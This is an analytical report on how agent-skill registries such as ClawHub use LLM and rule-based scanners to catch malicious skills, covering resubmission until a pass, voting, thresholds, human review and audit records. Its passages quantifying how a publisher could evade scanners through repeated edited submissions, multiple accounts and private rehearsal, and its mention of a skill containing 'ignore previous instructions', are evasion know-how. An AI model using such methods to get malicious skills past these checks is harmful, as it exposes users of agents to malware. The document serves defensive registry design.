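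The verdicts on repeated submissions are probably only partly independent. A cosmetic edit doesn't change what the tool does, so a model that blocked the tool for a clear reason will probably block it again. Fixed rules are even less affected by such edits. In skill-scanner, the rules alone are enough to block 320 of the 886 malicious skills. Those skills cannot pass, however many versions the publisher submits, unless an edit removes whatever triggered the rule.

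Edits based on feedback could work better than fresh draws. The scan results that ClawHub gives the owner of a blocked version include the reports of the separate scanners. If the pass probability starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each informed edit, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 56%, compared with 23% if it stays at 5%. The calculation is the same as before, except that each attempt has its own p:

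1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

Feedback also improves an honest author's odds of passing, ideally because the tool has become safer. But Yang and colleagues found that many false blocks came from missing declarations or poor documentation, which an author can fix without changing what the tool does.

So the 44% for 20 attempts is a plausible estimate for edited versions of a mixed group of tools, but it depends on assumed pass probabilities. Measuring them would require making harmless edits, such as reformatting, to a set of blocked skills and comparing the resulting verdict changes with those between repeated scans of the original files.

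### Has anyone done this?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker resubmitting a malicious skill to ClawHub until it passed. The threat is inferred from arithmetic and from what has happened in similar marketplaces.

Those precedents are only loosely similar. Koc and colleagues summarise a study of Alexa voice skills, whose developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. They also cite research on browser extensions, in which many infringing extensions resembled ones the marketplace had already vetted. Both show publishers getting around a one-time check, but neither involves repeated attempts at a check that is partly random.

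A public dispute on the ClawHub registry gives one example of resubmission. In a GitHub issue, the publisher of Clawsy, a menu bar app for OpenClaw users, asked for a rescan of version 0.9.34 and the removal of a "suspicious" flag. In *False positive*, the publisher, iret77, then contested the flag again with version 0.9.35. iret77 said that the flag was left over from version 0.9.33, which had included scripts and server code, and that the new package contained only two documentation files.

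Nothing suggests that Clawsy was an attack, and a suspicious flag isn't a block. But an attacker would produce the same sequence of a flag, an edit, a request for another scan, and another edit. Counting attempts wouldn't distinguish the two, so someone has to look at what changed.

### Tying the verdict to the files

A registry can recognise identical files by their hash, a short code calculated from their contents, and reuse the stored verdict. Changing even one character changes the hash. The files match even if they come from a different account.

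Identical copies are common among malicious skills. When Yang and colleagues removed exact duplicates across their datasets, the wild part of MalSkillBench shrank from 703 skills to 193. Some of the removed skills may have matched ones in MalWild, but that dataset has only 157, so roughly half of the 703 must have been copies of one another. The copies weren't necessarily second attempts after a block, but a registry that stored verdicts by hash would have needed to judge each set of files only once.

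Yang and colleagues left registry metadata out of their hash, and a registry should probably do the same, because otherwise a submitter could get a new scan just by changing the version number. Any real edit still gets a new scan. A registry could also ignore differences in spacing or formatting, but that can be risky because spacing sometimes affects how a program runs.

Hashes also help when files change after passing a scan. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found seven abandoned code repositories that outsiders could take over, affecting 121 skills listed in public indexes. If an index ties its verdict to a hash, the old pass won't apply to files a new owner has changed. Tools served over MCP have the same problem, since a server can change a tool's description after someone has approved it. A registry that stores only the server's address has no fixed content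 to hash, so the agent would need to check the description each time it connects.

The burden falls on honest authors whose skills are wrongly blocked. If a benign skill would pass 80% of scans but fails the first, its author must either appeal or edit a skill that has nothing wrong with it.

### Keeping a block in place until a person reviews it

A registry can make a block last until a human reviewer lifts it. A publisher can get around a block on a single version by editing it, but a block on the whole listing or the publisher's account stops edited versions too. In serious cases on ClawHub, OpenClaw can already place a publisher under a moderation hold, after which new uploads may start out hidden until staff have reviewed the problem.

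A publisher can escape a hold by opening another account, and may avoid the block entirely by testing the tool privately before submitting it. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they may become less careful if nearly every case is harmless.

The workload depends on which verdicts trigger a review. At an assumed 15 minutes each, reviewing the 206 skills rated malicious in the ClawHub snapshot would take about 52 hours. SkillSpector alone is far stricter. In the ClawHub reports that Yang and colleagues collected for 84,560 skills, it recommended against installing 45.8% of them, or about 38,700, which would take nearly 9,700 hours to review.

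Most such flags are probably false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in March 2026. The researchers then checked only the flagged skills that had a GitHub project, comparing each skill with the project's documentation and code and considering the project's age and activity. Of 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a project, only 15 still looked suspicious. They treat this result as a guide for sorting alerts, not as proof that the other skills are safe.

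That study also suggests that a good appeal should direct the reviewer to the surrounding project, which provides new evidence. A rescan only samples another verdict from the same scanner. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, owners can request a rescan of a skill they think ClawHub wrongly held or flagged, and some can submit an appeal that says what changed or why the flag is wrong.

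Rescans can't fix every false block. Of the 105 benign skills that skill-scanner blocked with Qwen3.6, at least 71 would fail every time because the fixed rules alone block them. Clearing them takes either a human reviewer or a change to the rules.

A hold for human review after one block would affect frequent publishers more often than others. ClawHub's command-line program can find every changed skill in a folder and publish each as a new version. If an honest author releases 20 versions of a skill and each has an independent 95% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be blocked. Repeated attempts help an attacker through the same arithmetic. Because the hold would catch many honest authors who publish often, it should have a short deadline for review, and users should keep access to the last version that passed.

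### Limiting the number of attempts

A cap on attempts limits k in the formula. A malicious tool that passes 5% of the time has a 14% chance of getting through within three attempts, compared with 64% within twenty.

ClawHub's published limits are meant to protect its servers from overload, not to restrict repeated attempts. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* allows 300 write requests a minute from one internet address and 3,000 from one access key, far more than 20 attempts would need. New listings may have a stricter limit. OpenSkillIndex's *ClawHub Rate Limited Publisher*, a page for a third-party tool, mentions a cap of five publications an hour, but even that would delay the twentieth attempt by only about four hours.

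A cap on attempts per account fails when someone opens several accounts. The registry can instead compare each submission with earlier blocked ones and count close matches together, whoever sends them. But near copies are often legitimate, because everything on ClawHub carries a licence that lets other people modify and republish it without credit. An attacker could also use up a rival's attempts by uploading bad copies of the rival's skill. It would be more sensible to send close matches to a reviewer than to block them automatically.

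Capping the number of attempts per tool does little against someone with many different tools. In the mixture where half the tools never pass, a tool submitted 20 times has a 44% chance of passing at least once. If an attacker instead submits 20 unrelated tools from that mixture once each, the chance that at least one passes is back up to 64%, because the attacker no longer relies on a single tool that may never pass. OpenClaw bans the bulk publishing of low-effort listings and attempts to manipulate its moderation systems, but enforcement still depends on someone noticing violations.

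The right cap on retries depends on how often honest authors pass on a retry. If benign skills pass 80% of scans and malicious ones 5%, one extra attempt cuts false blocks from 20% to 4% and raises the share of malicious skills admitted from 5% to just under 10%. A second cuts false blocks by only about three more percentage points but admits another 4.5% of the malicious skills. If malicious submissions are rare, the first retry may be worth allowing. In practice, some benign skills would fail every attempt, so honest authors would gain less than in this example.

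The registry should count only blocked submissions, or an author who publishes often will run out of attempts without having done anything wrong.

### Pooling the scores from every attempt

Retrying helps so much because the registry usually doesn't count earlier failures. Suppose AI-Infra-Guard scores a tool 40, 55 and 70 on three attempts, and a score of 60 or less blocks it. The tool passes if only the latest score counts, but stays blocked if the registry averages all three, which gives 55.

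A simple version of this rule would list a tool only when its passes outnumber its blocks. Let r be the chance that this ever happens, with no limit on attempts. The first scan passes with probability p. If it fails instead, the tool is one behind and has to gain one pass on its blocks twice, which happens with probability r². So

r = p + (1 − p)r²,

and for p below one half the solution is r = p / (1 − p).

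| Pass probability | At least one pass in 20 attempts | Passes ever outnumber blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 88% | 11% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 43% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Pooling removes almost all the benefit of trying again for a tool that rarely passes. With pooling, unlimited attempts raise a 5% chance of passing to 5.3%. Pooling removes much less of the benefit for tools with a nearly even chance of passing, which probably include some of the malicious skills that AI-Infra-Guard scanned in MalWild.

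Pooling requires the registry to recognise edited versions as the same tool, so new accounts and legitimate copies cause the same trouble as they do for a cap. Pooling also doesn't prevent private rehearsals, whose scores never reach the registry, so the first score the registry receives may already be a good one.

Under this rule, an honest author whose skill passes 80% of scans can recover fairly easily from an initial block. Passes will eventually outnumber blocks, after an average of 3.3 more scans. A benign skill that passes only 30% of scans has an 18% chance of ever recovering.

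Old scores also count against an author who fixes a real problem. After three blocks, even a perfect new version would need four passes before the registry listed it. A reviewer could clear the record after confirming the fix, or the registry could automatically give older scores less weight. The automatic approach would also help an attacker who keeps making edits, so a reviewer's decision is probably safer.

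### Delaying results and keeping some checks private

If the registry takes a day to return each verdict, 20 consecutive attempts take 20 days. The delay doesn't change the chance that an attempt passes, but it slows an attacker who uses each report to plan the next edit, and it gives staff more time to notice a pattern. An attacker with several accounts can submit versions in parallel, and one with a private copy of the scanner can get most of the feedback immediately.

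Honest authors face the delay every time they publish, and users may have to wait for an urgent security fix. ClawHub instead puts owners' rescan requests ahead of ordinary publishing work. This helps someone appealing a false block, but it also gives a persistent submitter faster answers. A registry could keep the first appeal fast and slow down only repeated requests for the same tool.

It could also return less detail. ClawHub hides the raw evidence for a flag from the public but shows it to the owner. Hiding it from owners too would leave them less informed when they edit, but they can't fix or contest a finding without knowing what it is. When a missing declaration causes a false block, the report may be all the owner needs to fix it.

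Private checks make rehearsal less reliable. Suppose a private check lets through 20% of the versions that are certain to pass every public check. A submitter with such a version has a 20% chance of success on the first attempt. If the private check judges each edited version independently, the chance of at least one success rises to 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. A private check is therefore weak without a limit on attempts. Its main benefit is forcing the submitter to make those attempts at the registry, where staff can count them.

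Keeping checks private also hides them from people who could find their mistakes. Yang and colleagues could trace errors in the open scanners to particular rules and prompts, but not errors in the closed services that skills.sh uses. OpenClaw says it publishes ClawScan so that people can see and improve how ClawHub scans skills. A registry could publish most of its scanner, keep a few checks private, and have a person review any block that comes from the private checks alone. The reviewer could then tell the author what to change without revealing the rule.

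## Do repeated scans, voting and better thresholds solve the problem?

A registry can scan each tool several times and combine the results into one verdict, instead of leaving the extra scans to submitters. This usually makes verdicts steadier, but it makes the verdict on a tool more accurate only if a single scan of that tool is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Three rules for five scans

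With five scans, the simplest rule is a majority vote, in which a tool passes if at least three scans pass it. Under a stricter rule, the tool passes only if all five scans pass it. If the scanner gives a score, the registry can average the five scores and compare the average with its usual threshold.

For independent scans with pass probability p, the chance of winning the majority vote is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

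The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five passes. Under "any block blocks", the chance of passing is p⁵.

| Chance of passing one scan | Majority of five | Any block blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

A majority vote pushes each tool towards the verdict it gets most often. With five scans per vote, a malicious tool that passes 30% of scans passes only 16% of votes, so voting helps. But a malicious tool that passes 60% of scans passes 68% of votes, so voting makes matters worse. With 101 scans per vote, that tool would pass about 98% of the time. A tool that has a 50% chance of passing each scan also has a 50% chance of passing the vote, however many scans the registry runs.

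Blocking a tool if any scan blocks it makes it much harder for malicious tools to pass, but it also blocks more tools from honest authors. If a single scan blocks a benign tool 5% of the time, at least one of five scans will block it 23% of the time. For 10,000 such tools, false blocks would rise from 500 to about 2,260.

Averaging scores and taking a majority vote can give different verdicts, in either direction. On AI-Infra-Guard's scale, a score of 60 or less is a block. Scores of 80, 80, 80, 20 and 20 pass by three votes to two, but their average is 56, which is a block. Scores of 60, 60, 60, 100 and 100 are blocked by three votes to two, but their average is 76, which is a pass.

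Averaging the scores uses more information than a majority vote, because it counts how far each score is from the threshold. If a malicious tool's scores follow a bell curve centered on 55 with a standard deviation of 15, the tool passes 37% of single scans, 27% of majority votes and 23% of averages. Real scores move in steps as findings appear or disappear between scans, so the advantage may be smaller. One scan with many stray findings can also outweigh four clean ones.

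### Voting reduces the gain from retries but doesn't end it

A resubmitted tool gets a new vote, so a persistent submitter can still wait for a lucky one.

| Chance of passing one scan | 20 attempts, one scan each | One five-scan vote | 20 attempts, five-scan votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.86% | 16% |
| 20% | 99% | 5.8% | 70% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 16% | 97% |

Voting works well against tools that rarely pass a scan, but unless the registry also limits attempts, it does almost nothing to stop a tool that passes 30% of scans. Over 20 attempts, the registry pays for up to 100 scans, while the submitter only has to upload the tool each time.

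These figures also assume that the five scans in a vote are independent. If they run within minutes of each other on the same server, they may share errors. Suppose that in 20% of votes, all the scans repeat the first one's verdict. The tool with a 10% pass probability would then pass 2.7% of votes instead of 0.86%, and its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts would rise from 16% to 42%. Running the scans at different times might reduce this problem, though it would delay the verdict.

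Voting helps only if verdicts can vary between scans. A fully repeatable scanner at temperature zero would return the same verdict all five times. A registry that controls its own model could instead scan at a higher temperature with five fixed seeds and take the majority verdict. The result would be repeatable and would depend less on any one seed.

### Cisco's consensus runs

Cisco's skill-scanner can run the model's analysis a chosen number of times and take a majority vote, according to *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, an unofficial guide. The guide lists no such option for NVIDIA's SkillSpector. SkillSpector does run a second model pass, but that pass isn't an independent vote because it reviews findings from the first.

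According to documentation from Cisco AI Defense, Cisco's product for securing AI systems, consensus runs keep the findings that most runs agree on. This can give a different result from voting on verdicts. For example, five runs might all block a malicious skill, two for stealing credentials, two for sending data to an outside address and one for hiding instructions. A vote on verdicts would block the skill, but a vote on findings would discard every finding because none appears in more than two runs. The skill would then pass unless a fixed rule blocked it.

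Voting on findings removes stray ones. In the Snyk test of repeated code reviews, half of the 161 findings that weren't on the reference list appeared in only one of five runs, so a majority rule would have removed them. But the result depends heavily on how the program matches findings across runs. If it requires the same file and line, it may discard a real attack that each run reports in a slightly different place.

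There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how consensus runs affect skill-scanner's recall or false-positive rate. The commands that Yang and colleagues list for their tests don't turn consensus runs on. In those tests, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 blocked 105 benign skills. Its fixed rules alone would block 71 of them, so voting on the model's findings could clear at most 34. Cisco's package page, *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages*, says that consensus modes reduce noise but that no configuration removes every error, and it recommends manual review for high-risk uses.

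### Errors that every scan repeats

A scanner's miss rate doesn't show whether voting will help. The table compares four invented scanners that each miss 10% of malicious tools in a single scan.

| How the misses arise | Missed after a five-scan majority vote |
|---|---|
| Every tool passes 10% of scans | 0.9% |
| One tool in ten always passes, the rest never do | 10% |
| One tool in five passes half its scans, the rest never pass | 10% |
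| 15% of tools pass two thirds of their scans, the rest never pass | 12% |

Real scanners probably have a mixture of these patterns. Yang and colleagues published flip rates but not majority-vote results, so the net effect of voting on accuracy is unknown.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the variation in a model's judgments into parts due to the item being judged, the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, the individual call, and combinations of these. Repeating a call with the same prompt and model averages out only the variation between calls.

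Messing had three models judge whether 141 responses from AI systems were safe, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination. This took 50,760 calls. The largest share of the variation, 43.9%, came from the combination of item and model, which means the models disagreed about which particular responses were safe. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

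Those shares won't apply directly to tool scanning. About 94% of the judgments were "safe", and the share for item and model was 87% under a different statistical method. The five prompts were rewordings with the same meaning, whereas Yang and colleagues added new instructions to skill-vetter, so the small prompt effect doesn't conflict with the large changes they found.

Messing's main calculations are for averages over many items, such as a benchmark score, where differences between items are one more source of uncertainty. A registry judges one tool at a time, and the differences between tools are what it wants to detect. For one tool, a simplified version of the remaining error variance is

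(prompt variance / number of prompts) + (model variance / number of models) + (call variance / number of scans).

In an invented example where the prompt contributes 10 to the error variance, the model 40 and the call 50, a single scan has an error variance of 100. Five scans with the same model and prompt reduce it to 60, and more repeats cannot bring it below 50. Five scans with five different models reduce it to 28. If each model also has a different prompt, it falls to 20.

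The formula leaves out any error that all the models and prompts share. Messing notes that averaging makes a result more precise but does not remove a shared bias.

Repeating scans would probably not fix several of the errors that Yang and colleagues traced. If skill-scanner leaves long instructions out of its prompt, it will leave them out every time. SkillSpector tells its model analysers not to report the kinds of attack assigned to its fixed rules, so if the rules miss such an attack, it can go unreported. One skill-scanner rule reports shell access as undeclared even when a benign skill has declared it, because it accepts only an exact match for the tool's name.

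Across three models, AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills 412 times. In 324 of those cases, it found the malicious content and then dropped it. The models dropped 120 of these findings as outside their scope, 90 because there was no executable code, and 65 because they found no direct harm. A model that follows the same instructions will probably reach these conclusions again. Another 29 findings disappeared from the final report without explanation, and a second scan seems more likely to catch those.

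Repeated scans can also hide a badly written rule. In a post about using models to label conversations, Cisco argues that the remaining disagreement between leading models points to ambiguous sentences in the instructions rather than noise that voting should remove. The two conflicting lines about credentials in skill-vetter are an obvious example. Rewriting the checklist would resolve that conflict for every later skill, while a three-to-two vote on invoice-sync would only decide which line the scanner follows that day.

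### Does it help to use different models?

A vote among different models can correct errors that only one of them makes, but the majority can also outvote the only model that is right. Yang and colleagues' single-run results on the 95 malicious skills in MalWild include an example of each.

With skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 blocked 87 of them, DeepSeek-V4 blocked 88 and GPT-5.4 blocked only 37. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 must have blocked at least 80 of the same ones, so a two-out-of-three vote would have blocked at least 80. The vote would have protected an operator who might otherwise have chosen GPT-5.4.

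With AI-Infra-Guard, Qwen3.6 blocked 69 malicious skills, GPT-5.4 blocked 45 and DeepSeek-V4 blocked nine. A two-out-of-three vote blocks a skill only if GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4 blocks it, and together they blocked at most 54. The vote would therefore have missed at least 15 more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 did alone.

An operator who knows which model works best in a particular scanner may do better using that model alone than taking a vote among several. Voting is most useful as protection against choosing a weak model, when the operator doesn't know which one is best or when the ranking changes from one kind of attack to another.

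### What different scanners say about the same skills

Koc and colleagues compared three different scanners on the ClawHub snapshot of 67,453 skills. VirusTotal collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. The second scanner uses fixed rules to find risky patterns in text and code. SkillSpector uses a language model to look for risks in a skill's instructions and the powers it requests.

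At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills scanned. Koc and colleagues also calculated the overlap for each pair of scanners, dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number either flagged. The highest was 10.4%, between SkillSpector and the fixed rules.

That 10.4% makes the two scanners look less related than they are. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the fixed rules flagged 4,434, so the overlap couldn't have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the rules did. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. Koc and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, of only 0.082. But the difference in how many skills the two scanners flagged limits kappa to about 0.14.

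Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar spread on another registry. They compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: the registry's three outside services, Cisco's skill-scanner and their own analysis with GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills. Of those, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and just 33 had flags from all five. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged. The percentages differ because the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged about three times as many skills.

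The share of skills blocked therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. Of those 27,111 skills, 31% would be blocked if one flag were enough, 2.7% if at least three of the five scans had to flag a skill, and 0.12% if all five had to. Nobody knows how many of the skills are malicious, so these figures can't be used to decide which rule is right.

### Why these scanners shouldn't vote on one question

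Voting makes sense when every scanner checks for the same thing. For invoice-sync, VirusTotal would check whether the script matches known malware, while SkillSpector would check whether the skill asks for more access than its purpose requires. Finding no known malware does little to show whether the access is excessive. Even scanners with similar designs look for different things. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* lists memory poisoning (planting false information in an agent's stored memory) and MCP-specific risks among the threats that SkillSpector covers and Cisco's skill-scanner doesn't.

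The counts from Koc and colleagues show what a vote among ClawHub's three scanners would do. The last column uses the 206 skills labelled malicious in the registry's final verdict. A language model produces that verdict, so it doesn't prove that the skills are malicious. The table gives ranges because the published counts don't show exactly which scanners agreed on these skills.

| Rule | Skills flagged | Of the 206 with a malicious verdict |
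|---|---|---|
| Any one scanner | 35,600 | 156 |
| At least two of three | 6,447 | 22 to 34 |
| All three | 468 | 0 to 12 |

A majority vote would flag 6,447 skills and still miss at least 172 of the 206. VirusTotal alone flagged 150 of them, but in most cases neither of the other two scanners did.

In this snapshot, skills that SkillSpector flagged were less likely than skills overall to have a malicious verdict. The verdict was malicious for 0.3% of all skills, 0.04% of those that SkillSpector flagged and 2.9% of those that VirusTotal flagged. Counting a SkillSpector flag as a vote for "malicious" would therefore push the result in the wrong direction.

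Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each scanner inspects, since malware tends to sit in bundled code, but that may not be the whole explanation. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills, yet in tests by Yang and colleagues it blocked 69% to 94% of the malicious skills, depending on the model. Koc and colleagues count a missing result as no flag, and 1,247 skills in the snapshot had no clear SkillSpector result. Some of the 192 unflagged skills could be among them.

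SkillSpector's flags are more useful for deciding which skills to look at more closely before trusting them. It flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry rated suspicious, a label that tells users to take that closer look. One of the suspicious skills controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It appears to be genuine, but it can take commands through Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear. A user might object to that, even though an antivirus engine wouldn't be expected to flag it.

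It makes more sense to give each scanner its own threshold for the problem it can detect. A confirmed malware match could block a skill even if SkillSpector didn't flag the skill, while undisclosed access could lead to a warning or a review. Voting is better suited to combining repeated answers to the same question.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let q be the probability that a tool is malicious, given its scan results. Let F be the cost of blocking a benign tool and M the cost of passing a malicious one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

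q > F / (F + M).

If passing a malicious tool does 50 times as much harm as blocking a benign one, the registry should block any tool with more than about a 2% chance of being malicious. If it does only five times as much harm, the threshold is about 17%.

The probability that a tool is malicious depends on both the scan result and how common malicious tools are. If 1% of submissions are malicious, skill-vetter's error rates with Qwen3.6 mean that a skill it blocks has about a 13% chance of being malicious. That is enough to justify a block if missing a malicious skill is 50 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. If it is only five times as harmful, the registry should gather more evidence, even though the scanner recommends blocking.

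A scanner's score or confidence value isn't this probability. ClawHub's final model call reported high confidence for 87.1% of the skills in the snapshot, but that doesn't mean 87.1% of its verdicts were right. To convert scores into probabilities, a registry would have to check how often skills with each score turn out to be malicious, using human labels on a sample that resembles its real submissions.

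The same costs can be used to choose how many passes to require from repeated scans. In this example, 100 of 10,000 submissions are malicious. Malicious submissions pass 30% of scans, and benign ones pass 95%. Costs are in units of one false block, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Passes required | Benign tools blocked | Malicious tools passed | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
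|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan only | 495 | 30 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Three of five | 11 | 16 | 170 | 830 |
| Four of five | 224 | 3 | 250 | 380 |
| Five of five | 2,240 | 0.2 | 2,240 | 2,250 |

A simple majority vote gives the lowest weighted error total when a miss counts as much as 10 false blocks, and a four-out-of-five vote gives the lowest when a miss counts as much as 50. Both produce fewer misses and fewer false blocks than a single scan. The gains would be smaller if some malicious tools passed most of their scans or if the scans tended to make the same errors.

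### A middle band for human review

A registry could approve tools that pass four or five scans, block those that pass none or one, and send the rest to a person. In the same example, reviewers would get about 267 tools, of which 44 would be malicious, or one in six compared with one in 100 among all submissions. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours. Only three malicious tools would be approved automatically, as under the four-out-of-five rule, but a person would review the 223 or so benign tools instead of the registry blocking them.

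Some evidence suggests that unstable verdicts are a good guide to which cases people should check. In another of Messing's tests, models judged which country each of 50 responses about political institutions favoured. The more the verdict on a response varied, the less often the models agreed with the majority of nine human raters (correlation −0.68). But that variation came from changing the model, prompt and temperature, so repeated scans under fixed settings may be a weaker guide.

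The human raters in that test didn't agree closely either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judging political bias is more subjective than looking for stolen credentials, but reviewers of borderline skills also have to judge purpose and disclosure. A registry may therefore want two reviewers for its hardest cases.

The middle band has to be narrow enough for the available staff to review. ClawHub's "suspicious" label works as such a band, but it covered 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of the snapshot. Reviewing them all would take almost 6,400 hours at 15 minutes each, so in practice most of the checking is left to users. For 56.3% of these skills, SkillSpector was the only one of the three scanners to raise a flag.

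Some cases in that band clearly deserve human review. A skill called agent-tinman had a VirusTotal detection and contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and the registry kept it marked as suspicious until a person could review it. A registry with few reviewers could start with conflicts like this one, or with the 0.4% of verdicts (about 270 skills) that ClawHub's model reported with low confidence. It would first have to check whether low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often.

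A band based on disagreement will not catch a malicious tool that passes every scan, so reviewers should also see a small random sample of tools that passed unanimously.

### Separate cuts for blocking and reinstating

If a registry rescans published tools, a tool that scores near the threshold can disappear and reappear. One remedy is to use two thresholds. The registry then removes a published tool only if its score falls well below the usual threshold, and restores a blocked one only if its score rises well above it.

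If a tool's scores average 62 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, two scans will disagree about 49% of the time with a single cutoff at 60. If the registry instead blocks tools at 50 or below and reinstates them at 75 or above, the tool has about a 12% chance of being blocked at each rescan while it is published, and about a 10% chance of being reinstated at each rescan while it is blocked.

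This also makes a retry less likely to succeed, since under the single cut the blocked tool would have had a 58% chance of being readmitted on the next scan. But with the higher cut, it would still have an 87% chance of being readmitted within 20 rescans, so the higher cut doesn't replace a limit on attempts.

Using one threshold to block a tool and a higher one to reinstate it makes the tool's status depend on its history. Two identical tools with an average score of 62 could have different statuses because one happened to score low in a scan months earlier. That is hard to justify to the blocked tool's author. A human reviewer should be able to reinstate a tool that hasn't reached the higher threshold.

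### Stopping when the scans agree

Five scans cost five times as much as one, but a registry often doesn't need all five. Under majority voting, it can stop as soon as three scans agree, because any remaining scans can't change the result. This takes an average of 3.2 scans for a tool that passes 95% of the time and 4.1 for a tool that passes half the time. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, five scans with AI-Infra-Guard and GPT-5.4 cost about $2.77, and stopping early would cut that to about $1.75 for the tool that passes 95% of the time.

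The number of scans saved by stopping early depends on the voting rule. Under "any block blocks", the registry can stop at the first block, so a malicious tool that passes 30% of scans needs only 1.4 scans on average. A benign tool usually needs all five. Under a rule that requires four passes, the registry can't approve any tool before the fourth scan.

Sometimes the registry can skip the model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner's fixed rules were enough to block 391 skills. For those skills, voting would add model calls but could not change the verdict.

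Before the first scan, the registry has to set a rule for when to stop scanning. If staff can keep scanning until they like the result, they create the same bias as a submitter who retries until the tool passes.

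## What should a registry record, and when should it scan again?

A registry can promise to stop scanning at a point fixed in advance, but nobody can check that it did unless it stored every scan. Settling most disputes over verdicts also requires stored records. For example, a publisher whose tool was blocked in May and passed in June can't tell from the two verdicts whether the files changed, the scanner changed, or the results differed by chance. An audit record is a stored account of a scan with enough detail for a later reader to identify the cause.

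### Three standards for a record

The strictest standard is exact replay, in which an auditor runs the recorded software on the recorded inputs and gets the same output, token for token. Software developers already have a similar standard, the reproducible build. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) defines this as a build in which anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Users can then check the program without trusting the server that built it.

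ClawHub's rule engine meets this standard, at least in the six cases Yang and colleagues tried. They copied the engine's rule files from one fixed version of the source code and picked skills whose published reports came from that version. Before scanning, they checked the hash of every file against ClawHub's. Six is a small sample, but the engine contains no random step, so any mismatch would have pointed to a missing input.

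A language-model scanner can meet the same standard if the registry runs an open-weight model itself, accepts slower inference, keeps the whole setup fixed and saves copies of any outside data the scanner used. The registry should test replay on a busy server before promising it, because Zhu and Zhang found that repeated answers stopped matching under load.

A less demanding standard is for a registry to state how often repeat scans disagree, so that auditors can test the rate. Suppose a registry claims that two scans of the same files disagree 5% of the time. If that is true, an auditor who repeats 200 scans should see about 10 changed verdicts, and has less than a 5% chance of seeing 16 or more. The auditor can also check a single disputed verdict by rescanning that tool. If a blocked tool passes all 20 rescans, its chance of being blocked is probably below 14%, so either the block was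 bad luck or something has changed since.

The third standard is that a person can re-read the evidence and judge whether it supports the verdict. ClawHub's audit page for *LLM Tester*, a skill that compares language models, shows a CRITICAL finding with 94% confidence and the code behind it. The code reads the address of a model service from the computer's settings and sends a request there with an access key, as one would expect of such a skill. Re-reading the evidence can show that a verdict is unjustified but not how the model reached it, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its answer.

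| Standard | Registry runs the model | Closed remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Possible | Only for the steps before and after the model call |
| Repetition with a stated flip rate | Possible | Until the provider changes or retires the model |
| Evidence a person can re-read | Possible | Possible |

A registry can save the exact text the model returned, even if the model is a closed service. An auditor can then rerun the parsing, scoring and threshold on that text. This covers a good part of SkillSpector's decision but very little of ClawHub's final one, because ClawHub's model writes the verdict itself.

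### What each field tells an auditor

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Did the scanner read the same files that users install? |
| Scanner and rule version | Could new code or rules explain the change? |
| Full prompt, as sent | What did the model read, and what did the scanner leave out? |
| Model name, requested and returned | Did the provider switch models? |
| Temperature, seed and reasoning setting | How much chance was there in the answer? |
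| Serving software, chip, number format and caching | Could the arithmetic have differed? |
| Raw model outputs, including intermediate ones | Did the model find something that a later step dropped? |
| Scores and confidence values | How close was the decision? |
| Every run, including outvoted ones | Is this verdict typical for the tool? |
| Skipped and failed parts | Did the scanner look everywhere? |
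| Decision rule | How did the findings become a verdict? |
| Time and reason for the scan | Which verdict is current, and who asked for it? |
| Human overrides | Who changed the verdict, and why? |

The registry should hash each file separately, because a download may contain files that the publisher never sent. ClawHub adds some of its own, and OpenClaw describes an internal test that has to exclude them before comparing a download with the original submission.

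A version label is of little use if it can later refer to different software, as the tag "latest" can. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan runs its scanners by default in a software image with that tag. A hash of the image always refers to the same software.

The record also needs to show whether the scan used a language model. ClawScan runs SkillSpector with a model if the operator has configured a provider, and with rules alone if not, so the same command can start two very different scans. In OpenClaw's sample output for the skill that prints every environment variable, Cisco's scanner reports "SAFE" and no findings, but the printed excerpt doesn't show whether the scanner used a model.

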